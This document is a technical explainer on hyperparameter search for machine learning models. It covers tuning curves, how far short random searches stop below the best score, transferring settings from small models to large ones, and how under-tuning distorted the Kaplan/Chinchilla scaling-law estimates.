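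The bands need many trials. Lourie and colleagues estimate that a useful upper limit on the first k trials of the curve at 80% confidence requires running about 6.25 times k trials, so a band covering budgets up to eight takes 50. That is enough when the difference between models is large. With 48 trials each of DeBERTa and its successor DeBERTaV3, two language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the 80% bands did not overlap at any budget. Overlapping bands can still provide some evidence of a difference, which Lourie and colleagues tentatively call fair if each band excludes the other model's estimated curve and weak if only one does.

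### The coverage rule

A researcher planning a search has no scores yet, but the first formula still tells her something. Call a configuration good if it is in the top 5% of the search space, measured by the chance of drawing it. Each random trial misses the top 5% with probability 0.95, so all n miss it with probability 0.95^n, and

P(at least one trial in the top 5%) = 1 − 0.95^n

The chance that at least one of n random trials lands in the top 5% of configurations, 1 − 0.95^n, is about 51% for 14 trials and 95% for 59. The median tuning curve at 14 trials is therefore almost exactly at the 95th percentile of random configurations' scores. Reaching the top 1% with 95% probability takes 299 trials. Bergstra and Bengio used the 1% version, 1 − 0.99^n, to study how well random search finds a small target in a box.

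Using 95% for both figures is only a convention. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) points out that 59 runs support a different statement equally well: with probability 0.7, the highest result exceeds the level that 98% of results stay under. A researcher can use either statement, as long as she doesn't assume that a search is finished after 59 runs.

The rule is about rank within the search space, and even the top 5% of a bad space may be poor. Kim and colleagues' small language model did best with a weight decay of 1.6. A random search that drew weight decay from between 0 and 0.2 would satisfy the rule after 59 trials but could never try 1.6.

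Widening the space can also increase the number of trials needed to find a good model. In one of their experiments, Bergstra and Bengio tuned seven hyperparameters of a simple neural network, and eight random trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 trials. When they added choices about how to preprocess the images, many of which hurt performance, the search needed 32 trials to beat the grid consistently. With 64 or more trials, the wider search found better models than the narrower one had.

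The rule also doesn't measure how close the top 5% comes to the best configuration. Suppose a configuration works well only if each hyperparameter that matters is in the right fifth of its range. With two such hyperparameters, 4% of the space works well, and 59 random trials have a 91% chance of hitting it. With three, 0.8% of the space works well and the chance falls to 38%, and with four it is 9%. In every case, the 59 trials still have a 95% chance of including a configuration from the top 5%, but with three or four hyperparameters most of the top 5% doesn't work well.

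The search may also find a configuration from the top 5% and then lose it to a worse one that had a lucky run.

### Where the order of methods changes

*Show Your Work* used its curves to compare methods current in 2019, starting with two on the same film-review task: logistic regression, a linear model that works from word counts, and a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns in short stretches of text. Each got 50 random trials. The network's best validation accuracy was 40.5% and logistic regression's was 39.8%, so a table of best scores would put the network ahead. But the tuning curves cross at about ten trials, and with fewer, a researcher should expect a better result from logistic regression. Its results also varied less at every budget.

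The number of trials doesn't reflect how long each one takes. A logistic regression run took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a run of the network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor. Logistic regression could therefore run 250 trials in the time the network takes to run ten, though on different hardware. If the budget were measured in time, the crossover would come later, but how much later is unknown because the experiment stopped at 50 trials.

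The second experiment measured the budget in time. The researchers compared three ways of turning words into numbers for a classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative. The first, GloVe, gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The other two use ELMo, a neural network trained on a large body of text, which gives a word different numbers depending on the sentence around it. One kept ELMo's weights frozen, and the other continued to adjust them during training (fine-tuning). The researchers ran 50 trials of each and scaled the curves by average training time.

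GloVe alone was the best choice for budgets under about two hours, frozen ELMo between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo for much larger budgets such as ten days. GloVe led early partly because its runs were shorter. A GloVe run took 27 minutes and a frozen ELMo run nearly two hours, so a two-hour budget allowed about four GloVe trials but only one frozen ELMo trial. An earlier paper had concluded that freezing ELMo was better than fine-tuning it. On these curves, that conclusion holds for a one-day budget but not for a ten-day one.

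A tuning curve can also be used in reverse, to estimate how many trials a published score would take. When the researchers re-tuned four models for a science question-answering dataset called SciTail, the number of random trials needed to match the published accuracy on average ranged from two for a simple word-overlap baseline to 20 for the model the original paper proposed. With more trials, every model did substantially better than its published score, and which model did best depended on the number of trials. For BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage, matching the published score took about 55 trials and 18 days on one graphics processor. These estimates depend on the search ranges, which the 2019 researchers had to choose because the original papers didn't give them. They suspect that the original teams tuned by hand, in which case the number of tries could have been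 much smaller.

These models are long out of date, but the same effects appear in recent work on a much larger scale. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms that learn from recorded data to control simulated robots or play Atari games, with about 200 trials for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. On the continuous-control tasks, which mostly involve simulated robots, most of the gain in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On the Atari games, the ranking came close to its final order within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

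Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. That seems reasonable for finding a good configuration, but on the robot tasks it is less safe for deciding which algorithm is best. They also compare smaller budgets with their own full search, and a longer search might have changed the final ranking again. Some of the trials came from a method that favours promising regions of the search space, so the curves do not show pure random search.

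### What a tuning curve cannot show

A curve estimated from B trials cannot show what trial B + 1 would score. The 2019 formula averages only observed scores, so the curve flattens as it approaches the best of them. For the five scores above, it gives 79.98 for a budget of 20 trials and never passes 80. The curve would level off in the same way even if the sixth trial were going to score 90, so a flat curve does not show that the search has converged. *Show Your Work* explicitly makes no claim beyond the trials run. Extrapolating beyond them requires an assumption about the shape of the upper tail of the scores, as in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*.

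The derivation also needs independent draws from one fixed distribution, and manual tuning violates this. Suppose a researcher got the five scores in the order 70, 74, 75, 78, 80, using each result to decide what to try next. The formula estimates 75.4 for one trial and 77.3 for the best of two, but she had 70 after one trial and 74 after two. Someone repeating her procedure would need more trials than the curve suggests. Now suppose she started from well-known settings, scored 80 at once, and then tried four changes that each lowered the score. The formula still gives 75.4 for one trial, but anyone who copies her starting point should expect about 80. Both cases have the same five scores and so produce the same curve, which means the error can't be detected from the curve.

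Bayesian search and the step-by-step search that Kim and colleagues used also break the assumption that trials are independent draws from one distribution. Google's tuning guide recommends updating the search space between rounds. This helps researchers find a good model, but the trials then come from several distributions, and a curve computed from the pooled trials doesn't describe any search that was actually run. Hyperband, which stops weak trials early, is easier to accommodate. Lourie and colleagues note that its trials can count as independent if the researcher fixes the stopping thresholds in advance.

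Shuffling the trials afterwards doesn't restore independence. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, a standard optimiser, with the newer Muon, using 23 candidate configurations of each on four small tasks. They shuffled the candidates 10,000 times and measured regret, the gap in loss between the best candidate so far and the best of all 23. They averaged the loss over the whole training run.

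| Candidates tried | AdamW regret | Muon regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Muon seems harder to tune than AdamW on these figures. But Akhtar and colleagues built each set of candidates in stages, starting with 12, adding six where the first results suggested that better values lay outside the range, and then adding five more as a check. They warn that the figures describe choosing from part of these finished sets, not a new search. Someone starting from nothing would not have a set that earlier results had already improved. Regret measures each optimiser against its own best candidate, so it is zero by construction once all 23 are included, even if an untried configuration would do much better. For the same reason, Muon's higher regret doesn't mean it performs worse than AdamW. With the selected configurations, Muon had the lower test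 loss in all 20 paired runs.

Each curve also depends on the search space. A researcher who narrows the ranges around settings already known to be good will get a curve that rises faster, even with the same model family. *Show Your Work* therefore recommends reporting the ranges and the number of trials alongside the curve. Few of the papers it surveyed had given this information.

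## Estimating how far a short search stops below the best score

In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho propose a way to extend a tuning curve past its last trial, and they tested it on several thousand training runs. They argue that the best scores from a random search follow a simple curve and that its shape depends mainly on how many hyperparameters matter. With that number, a researcher can estimate how far a search of ten or a hundred trials is likely to stop below the best attainable score.

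### Why the best scores follow a simple curve

The argument is easiest for a measure where lower is better, such as loss, and without seed noise. The loss is lowest at the best configuration, so its slope there is zero. A small step away raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the step, so doubling the step makes the increase about four times as large. The configurations whose loss is within some small amount e of the minimum are therefore those within a distance proportional to √e of the best configuration.

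With one hyperparameter, those configurations form an interval whose length is proportional to √e. With two, they fill an ellipse whose area is proportional to √e × √e = e. With g hyperparameters, the volume is proportional to e^(g/2). A random search draws configurations almost evenly across such a small region, so the chance of landing in it is proportional to its volume. Writing a for the loss at the best configuration gives

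F(y) = ((y − a) / (b − a))^(g/2)

where F(y) is the probability that one random trial has a loss of y or lower. The constant b is the loss at which the curve would reach 1 if it continued that far. It isn't the worst loss in the search space, because the curve describes only the better trials, and a badly configured run can do far worse. The difference b − a measures how widely the search spreads its losses, and the rest of this section calls it the scale.

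The exponent contains g, which here means the effective number of hyperparameters, not the gap between two methods as in the earlier formula. Some hyperparameters barely affect the loss near the best configuration. Others trade off, so that raising one can cancel the effect of raising another. Each of these flat directions does not count in the volume calculation, so g is usually smaller than the number of hyperparameters in the search. Lourie, He and Cho tuned seven hyperparameters, over the same ranges, on three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and ConvNext Tiny) and estimated g to be 2 for all three. For DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3, with five hyperparameters, they estimated it to be 1.

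Real scores also vary with the seed. Lourie, He and Cho add normally distributed noise of the same size to the score of every good configuration, and call the resulting curve the noisy quadratic. Its four constants are a, b, g and the size of the noise. To check the noise assumption, they retrained eight ResNet18 configurations from across the range of results 128 times each. Each configuration except the worst gave a bell-shaped spread of error rates, and the standard deviation was about 0.12 percentage points for each of the six best.

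### The gap after k trials

For a measure where lower is better, the earlier formula for the best of several trials becomes

P(best ≤ y) = 1 − (1 − F(y))^k

The median search is at the loss where this probability equals 0.5, which happens when F(y) = 1 − 0.5^(1/k). Substituting the formula for F(y) and solving for the distance from a gives

median gap = (b − a) × (1 − 0.5^(1/k))^(2/g)

The table gives the median gap as a fraction of the scale, b − a.

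| Trials | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 4 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 50 | under 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Halving the gap takes about twice as many trials when g is 2, four times as many when g is 4, and eight times as many when g is 6. A follow-up paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar calculation for the average gap. If a and b stay the same, 100 trials with g = 2 get as close to the best loss, on average, as about 14 trials with g = 1 or 858 with g = 3.

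If a paper ran ten random trials, a reader can infer little about how far its score is from the best attainable without some idea of g and the scale. The same formula works for accuracy with the direction reversed. If the scale is five points of accuracy, the reported score is typically 0.3 points below the best attainable when g is 2, 1.3 points below when g is 4, and 2.0 points below when g is 6. Running ninety more trials would typically gain 0.3, 0.9 or 1.1 points, respectively. The reported score is a lower bound in all three cases, but it is close enough to the best attainable to use as an estimate only when g is 2.

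These are medians, and individual searches vary a lot. With g = 2 and a five-point scale, 10% of ten-trial searches stop at least one point below the best score, about three times the median gap.

These researchers mostly report effective numbers of 1 or 2, so the left half of the table has the most evidence behind it. The right half shows what would follow if more hyperparameters mattered. The gap can be large even when g is low, because the scale can be large. Also, g can vary within one kind of model, since *Small-Scale Experiments* finds that it falls as models grow.

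A researcher who doesn't know the scale can estimate the remaining gap from the tuning curve. Because the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−2/g), it can be calculated from the gain over the last doubling of the trials. If going from 25 to 50 trials improved the expected best score by 0.2 points, the remaining gap is about 0.07 points for g = 1, 0.2 for g = 2, 0.5 for g = 4 and 0.8 for g = 6. The same nearly flat curve can therefore leave a gap more than ten times as large when g is 6 as when g is 1. Bengio, who recommended looking for a plateau in such a curve, warned that the running best of one search can look flat while the average over many subsets of its trials is still improving.

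The gap formula ignores seed noise, which matters once the gap shrinks to about the size of the noise. With g = 2, a scale of five points and noise of 0.12 points, that happens after about 30 trials. Lucky runs can then keep raising the best recorded score even if the search no longer finds better configurations.

### Tests on real searches

Lourie, He and Cho ran 1,024 random trials in each of three settings. They varied six hyperparameters when training a 33-million-parameter language model from scratch, five when fine-tuning DeBERTaV3 to compare pairs of sentences, and eight when training ResNet18 to classify images. The fitted curve stayed inside the 95% confidence bands around the observed scores in every setting.

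The curve described the best 44% of scores for the language model, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18. The median best score from two trials ranks about 29% of the way down from the top, so the gap formula applies from the second trial onwards in all three settings. For AlexNet and ConvNext Tiny, the curve described the best 18% and 20% of scores, so the formula applies from about the fourth trial.

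The formula can start to apply even later. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the noisy quadratic covered only about 7% to 8% of the scores for language models with four million parameters, though it covered as much as half for the largest models. At 7% coverage, the formula starts to apply at about ten trials, so the first two rows of the table would be unreliable.

A stricter test is whether a short search predicts a long one. In each of the three main settings, Lourie, He and Cho drew 48 of the 1,024 trials, fitted the curve to those alone, and compared the predicted tuning curve with the one from all 1,024. Their baseline was the distribution-free bands that Lourie and colleagues proposed in 2023, which assume nothing about how the scores are distributed. At 80% confidence, those bands gave no useful limit beyond eight trials. The fitted bands were narrower, continued past 48 trials, and contained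 the true curve wherever the distribution-free bands did.

The fitted curves' single best guesses were not much more accurate than the distribution-free estimates. The curves mostly smoothed out those estimates, and both methods made similar errors when the 48 trials were unrepresentative. The fit does add a usable range for budgets that nobody has run, but one draw per setting can't show whether the 80% bands contain the true value 80% of the time. Even if the bands were perfectly calibrated, at least one of the three would miss nearly half the time.

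If the curve holds for the best 34% to 57% of scores, a 48-trial search has about 16 to 27 trials in that region, but a ten-trial search has only three to six, which is too few to estimate the method's four constants. Someone reading a ten-trial paper therefore has to take g and the scale from a larger search on a similar model with similar search ranges, and the result is only a rough guide.

### What a good fit can hide

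The constant a is the lowest expected loss inside the search space, which may be worse than the best the model family can do. For ConvNext Tiny, the noisy quadratic fitted the 512 trials very well, but the best accuracy among them was 74.9%, while the model's developers had reached 82.1%. Lourie, He and Cho had written the search ranges for ResNet18, a much smaller network, and they explain that the limit of 100 passes over the data was too low for ConvNext Tiny to converge fully. They count the good fit as a success because it shows that the theory doesn't need fully trained models. But an estimate of the constant a from this search would be about seven points too pessimistic for someone who can train longer.

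Their proof assumes that the best configuration lies inside the space, not on its border. A good fit doesn't confirm this. If the loss is still falling when a hyperparameter reaches the end of its range, the loss near the border changes in proportion to the distance from it, not to the square of that distance. The configurations whose loss is within e of the best then lie within a distance proportional to e in that direction, instead of √e. The curve keeps the same form, but g is larger by one. A researcher would see a good fit, conclude that the model was slightly harder to tune, and miss the better settings outside the range.

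A bad fit is more informative. *Small-Scale Experiments* treats one as a sign that the search probably missed the optimum, or that the model or code has a fault. The paper compares two versions of a 134-million-parameter language model with different placements of the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. At the end of training, the curve covered half the scores for one version and a tenth for the other. The researchers conclude that the search seems to have found the optimum for both versions, but that the second is harder to tune.

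Lourie, He and Cho advise starting with the search space limits one would use for a grid search. Tighter limits make the simple curve appear sooner but are more likely to exclude the optimum.

The researcher must also choose a cut-off, the loss below which the curve should hold. A cut-off that is too loose includes configurations that don't follow the curve, and one that is too tight leaves few trials to fit. The recommended method is to fit the curve with several cut-offs and keep the loosest one that looks right on a plot. Two people could choose differently, and the 44%, 57% and 34% figures depend on this judgement too.

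Manual tuning doesn't produce a random sample to fit, so the method can't be used for much published work. A reader can still use the table to see how far below the best score a ten-trial random search would have stopped, but that gap isn't an estimate for a manual search.

### Two cheaper checks

Two simpler checks work for any kind of search. They can show that a search stopped too early, though not by how much.

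One way to judge whether a search stopped short is to look at where the best values lie in their ranges. In a grid, this means checking whether the winner is at the end of a range. In a random search, the single best trial is weak evidence, because even if a hyperparameter has no effect, its value in the best trial will fall in the top or bottom tenth of the range 20% of the time. Several of the top trials together give better evidence. If a hyperparameter has no effect, the chance that the five best trials all fall in the top fifth of its range is about one in 3,000, so a cluster like that is a strong reason to extend the range and run more trials.

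Sometimes practical limits determine where a search range ends. Kim and colleagues found that smaller batches gave lower loss for the same amount of data, but stopped at 64 sequences, the smallest practical size for their hardware. Even smaller batches would therefore probably have lowered the loss further, though their result may be the lowest that was practical on their hardware. Besides the learning rate, they capped the weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and report that the caps affected three of their searches.

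The other check is whether a configuration is locally optimal, meaning that raising or lowering any one hyperparameter by one step doesn't improve the result. Kim and colleagues used this as the stopping rule for the step-by-step search described earlier, a simplified version of the one in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They restricted the learning rate to 1 or 3 times a power of ten, the number of passes to powers of two, and weight decay to zero or 0.1 times a power of two. Checking a configuration takes at most two extra runs per hyperparameter. Someone who has tuned by hand can run the check at the end without restarting the search.

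The check can miss improvements that need two changes at once. Raising the learning rate alone might increase the loss from 3.50 to 3.53, and raising weight decay alone might increase it to 3.52, while raising both lowers it to 3.46. Testing every combination of single steps would catch this, but it takes 26 runs with three hyperparameters and 728 with six. Large steps can also miss a better setting that lies between two neighbours. If each neighbour gets only one run, a lucky seed can make a poor configuration look locally optimal.

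In the same study, the best weight decay was far above the usual default of 0.1. Even for the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, it was eight times the default, and for the two largest it was about thirty times, or five doublings.

Even a wide random search could have missed these values. The language-model search by Lourie, He and Cho sampled weight decay between 0.0001 and 1. That range was probably wide enough for a model with 33 million parameters trained on about six billion tokens of text, but it would have excluded the best value for every model in the other study except the smallest.

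Leaving one hyperparameter at a bad default also changes the best values of the others. With weight decay at 0.1, the best number of passes over the data was eight for the two smaller models and four for the two larger ones. When Kim and colleagues also tuned weight decay, those numbers doubled to sixteen and eight, respectively. A team that kept weight decay at 0.1 and carefully tuned only the learning rate and the number of passes could have found best values well inside their ranges, with no single step that improved the loss. Both checks would have passed, because neither tests a hyperparameter that the search never varied.

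## Settings tuned on small models and carried to a large run

A developer who can afford only one large training run cannot search for settings at full size. She tunes smaller models and uses their settings for the large run, so if the small search missed better settings, the large run will not use them. Imbue's *Scaling Laws For Every Hyperparameter Via Cost-Aware HPO*, a post by an AI company about its tuning software, describes the standard practice as tuning small models and hoping the same values suit larger ones, sometimes with a little more tuning at the end. It also reports an informal survey of researchers, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, in which at least two-thirds of respondents used fewer than 25 trials.

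Copying settings unchanged from small models to a large run is risky because the best settings change as models grow. Developers can instead set up training so that the best learning rate stays the same at every size, or fit a formula that predicts the best settings for the large model.

### Keeping the best learning rate the same

Most language models train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every update. A hidden layer computes each output as a sum over n inputs, where n is the model's width. If all n weights move in a consistent direction, the output changes by about n times the learning rate. Doubling the width therefore doubles the change, so a learning rate that suited the small model is too high for the large one. Dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by the width cancels this effect.

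The embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token, has no such sum, so its learning rate should stay the same at every width. A developer who goes from a width of 256 to 2,048 divides the hidden layers' learning rate by eight and leaves the embedding layer's unchanged. Both rates are multiples of one base learning rate, which she tunes on the small model and keeps for the large one.

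Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is a full set of rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones. In its best-known test, *Tensor Programs V* (2022) applied settings tuned on a model with about 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, put the extra compute at roughly 7%.

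The derivation of muP assumes a fixed amount of data and few updates compared with the width, and real runs break both assumptions. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, investigated why muP still works. They trained models with all 16 combinations of four differences between muP and the standard set-up, at widths from 128 to 2,048. Changing only the embedding layer's learning rate brought the standard set-up roughly level with muP. The standard set-up gives every layer the same learning rate, so lowering it to suit wide hidden layers also lowers it for the embedding layer. The embedding layer then learns too slowly, and training becomes unstable near the best learning rate.

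A large run changes more than width. *Don't be lazy* (2025) extends the rules to depth and tests them on models with 2 to 128 layers. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) adds rules for batch size and training length. In its experiments, done at Apple, the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of updates, so a run four times as long needed about half the learning rate. A batch four times as large needed twice the learning rate and twice the weight decay. A developer who used muP for width but ignored training length could still start the large run with the wrong learning rate.

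### Fitting a formula for the best settings

A team can also find the best settings at several sizes by brute force and fit a curve through them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 3,700 language models with 60 million to one billion parameters, using nearly a million GPU-hours. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, their formula, the Step Law, is

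learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues had kept this combination of model size and token count out of the fit as a test. They trained 120 models with that combination, using different learning rates and batch sizes, and the formula's settings came within 0.1% of the lowest loss. Four older formulas gave losses 0.4% to 1% above the lowest. The comparison somewhat favours the Step Law, because the older formulas came from teams with other training schedules, and Li and colleagues found that the schedule changes the best learning rate.

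A formula like this is safest within the range it was fitted on. Romanyukov and colleagues tested the Step Law on models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, using 815 runs for their main fit. It overestimated the best learning rate at every combination of model size and data, by a median factor of four. For a million parameters and 100 million tokens, the original formula gives about 0.027 and their refitted one about 0.007. The power-law form still fitted fairly well, with different constants. Model size may not be the only reason for the gap, since they also used simpler text, a much smaller vocabulary, a different warm-up and only one seed. Developers of very large models also have to extrapolate, but upward, and they usually can't afford to check the result.

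Both approaches still need a good search on the small models. With muP, the best learning rate carries over to the large model only if the small search found it, and a formula is fitted to whatever optima the small searches reported.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreement

In the most expensive known case of this problem, small-model settings distorted the choice of how to divide a large model's training compute between model size and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on less data or a smaller one on more. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute, and it can also give the best division of compute. If the best model size grows as compute to the power a, the best amount of data grows as compute to the power 1 − a.

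In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.88. With ten times the compute, a developer should then make the model 7.6 times larger and use only 1.3 times as much data. This result influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the exponent at 0.5, so model size and data should each grow about 3.2-fold. They concluded that existing models had too many parameters for their training data, and trained Chinchilla, which has about 70 billion parameters and beat larger models trained with a similar compute budget.

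Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the difference came from learning-rate decay, because Kaplan's team had not matched the decay to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting its set-up one step at a time. They used 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters. On their main dataset, the exponent changed as follows:

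| Set-up, with each correction added to those above | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and an optimiser constant by model size (decay removed again) | 0.50 |

Leaving the output layer out of the parameter count understated the size of the smallest model by over 90% and that of the largest by about 8%, which made small models appear to need much less compute than they did.

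The warm-up and the tuning both used one setting for every model size. Kaplan's team warmed up the learning rate over about 1.6 billion tokens, which was often more than the best total amount of training for small compute budgets. Porian and colleagues instead warmed it up over as many tokens as the model has parameters. The batch size had a similar problem. At 524,288 tokens per batch, a five-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter gets about 200 updates. With the batch size Porian and colleagues chose for that model, it gets about 2,500.

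These settings changed the exponent as well as the losses because they did the most harm at small compute budgets. With little compute, a run could only finish its warm-up, or get enough updates, if the model was very small and trained on more tokens. At larger budgets the settings did less harm, and the best model size quickly approached what it would have been with better settings, so the fitted line was too steep.

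How much each correction changes the exponent depends on the order in which the corrections are made, but the effect of tuning seems fairly stable. When Porian and colleagues restored the old warm-up and compute count but kept the tuned settings, the exponent was 0.72, close to an adjusted figure of 0.73 that Kaplan's team had also published. Tuning therefore lowered the exponent by about 0.1 whether it came first or last. Learning-rate decay, originally suspected as the cause, made little difference.

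One weakness is that they tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla recommends, which could have biased the result toward that ratio. They estimated the effect of tuning ideally for each ratio and found that it was probably small. Imbue's post offers some independent support. Its software tuned 19 hyperparameters over 340 runs, with models from 19 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Imbue reports the same exponents as Chinchilla on the same dataset.

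### How many trials a scaling law needs

In *Small-Scale Experiments: Are We There Yet?*, Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning is needed before a scaling law appears. Other researchers had concluded that laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were unreliable. The team trained language models at seven sizes, each about double the last, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. They drew over 800 random configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, warm-up and three other hyperparameters.

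They fitted the usual formula, which is

loss = floor + A / N^α + B / D^β

where the floor is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and the other constants come from the fit. They fitted it to the four smallest sizes and tested it on the three larger ones. With four configurations per size, there was no visible law. With 16, the results were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate.

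The threshold is uncertain because they tried nothing between 64 and 256. They also searched wide ranges, including learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and a researcher with narrower, well-placed ranges would probably need fewer trials. Still, the survey respondents who used fewer than 25 trials would have too few at these sizes if their ranges were similar.

Other choices in the method mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Choosing the best configuration for each combination of size and data, instead of one for each size, halved the squared error on the largest model. Decaying the learning rate cut that error by 98%. Lourie and colleagues class this as a refinement because a rough law was visible without it. But a learning-rate schedule is also a setting fixed before training, so their result could equally count as more evidence for the importance of tuning.

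Small models needed more trials because a smaller share of their random configurations performed well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the estimated best attainable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random trials therefore have about a 28% chance of finding such a configuration at the small size and a 73% chance at the large one. Reaching 73% at the small size takes 16 trials. The effective number of hyperparameters also fell towards one as the models grew.

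### How a short search bends a trend

A short search raises the loss of small models by a larger percentage than the loss of large ones, so the fitted line is both too high and too steep. If the percentage were the same at every size, the line would shift upwards but keep its slope.

Lourie and colleagues work out how an error at one size affects a prediction at another in the simple case of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of size and excess loss (the loss minus its floor). The table applies their formula to four sizes and a prediction at 268 million parameters. The excess losses are invented for illustration.

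| Model size (parameters) | Weight in the prediction | Excess loss after a short search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | −1.1 | 8% |
| 8 million | −0.2 | 4% |
| 17 million | 0.7 | 2% |
| 34 million | 1.6 | 1% |

The weight is how much a one-unit error at that size changes the predicted log-loss. The smallest model has a negative weight because raising its loss lowers the other end of the line. Together, these errors make the predicted loss at 268 million about 6% too low. If the excess were 4% at every size, the prediction would be 4% too high.

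So a line fitted to four losses, each an upper bound on the best attainable loss at its model size, can predict a loss below the best attainable one for a larger model. The same effect can distort a comparison between two methods. If one method is harder to tune at small sizes, its small models look worse than they should, its line falls faster, and it appears to scale better.

Extrapolation is fragile even after a fairly thorough search. The researchers fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because the estimated floor varied widely from sample to sample.

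### Pre-norm and post-norm

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the question of where a transformer should put its normalisation layers, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. The original transformer of 2017, the design behind most language models, put them after each block's output had joined the main stream of numbers (post-norm). Later designs put them before the block's computation (pre-norm), and a theoretical paper in 2020 led to wide acceptance of pre-norm.

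They trained both versions at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, trying 128 pre-norm configurations at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried 511, 512 and 128 configurations, respectively. They fitted a law to the two smaller sizes and checked it on the largest.

Pre-norm had the better law over the sizes tested, and that law also predicted the largest model's loss very well. Post-norm's law was less accurate, and even at 134 million parameters many post-norm configurations clustered around a clearly worse loss. On several question-answering tasks, models with equal loss had similar accuracy whether they used pre-norm or post-norm, which supports ranking the two by loss.

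The extrapolation was less clear. When each version had its own floor, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond the data, but when they shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The researchers attribute the apparent crossover to the noisy estimate of the floor. Leftover tuning error in the small post-norm models could have the same effect, as in the worked example above, and the researchers say that post-norm's law could use more tuning. They base their conclusion on the range they tested, which seems right. They also knew the accepted answer before they started, so the case shows that small experiments can recover a known result, but it is weaker evidence that such experiments would have settled an open question.

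### Do large models tolerate poor tuning?

If large models were insensitive to their settings, a rough transfer would be good enough and the quality of the small search would hardly matter. Decent evidence supports part of this view. The share of near-best configurations rose steadily as models grew to 134 million parameters. Porian and colleagues found that a better warm-up and tuned settings each cut the loss by up to 0.5 at small compute budgets, but hardly improved it at the largest ones, with models of up to 901 million parameters. At one billion parameters, the older formulas that Li and colleagues tested raised the loss by at most 1%.

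But a fixed margin becomes a looser test as models improve. At a typical four to five characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token, the unit Porian and colleagues used. A model can be that close to its best loss and still have wasted much of its compute, because at large sizes a lot of extra compute lowers the loss only slightly.

Kalra and Barkeshli measured sensitivity to learning-rate errors relative to the improvement that extra width still offers. With a fixed number of updates, sensitivity fell as models widened, up to about a billion parameters. When they gave each model 20 tokens per parameter, as a developer following Chinchilla would, wider models were still mostly less sensitive without weight decay, but this advantage largely disappeared with strong weight decay. They think this is because nobody yet knows how weight decay should change with size in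 that setting. They ran each configuration with only one seed.

Some settings matter more at scale. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, decaying the learning rate helped more as compute grew. The usual weight decay also hurt Kim and colleagues' largest model more than a smaller one, though both were trained on very little data.

Errors in the settings are also tolerable only when they are small. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that training diverges abruptly above a certain learning rate, and that this threshold differed between parts of the network, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. A learning rate of half the best value may do little harm, while one of twice the best value can make training diverge.

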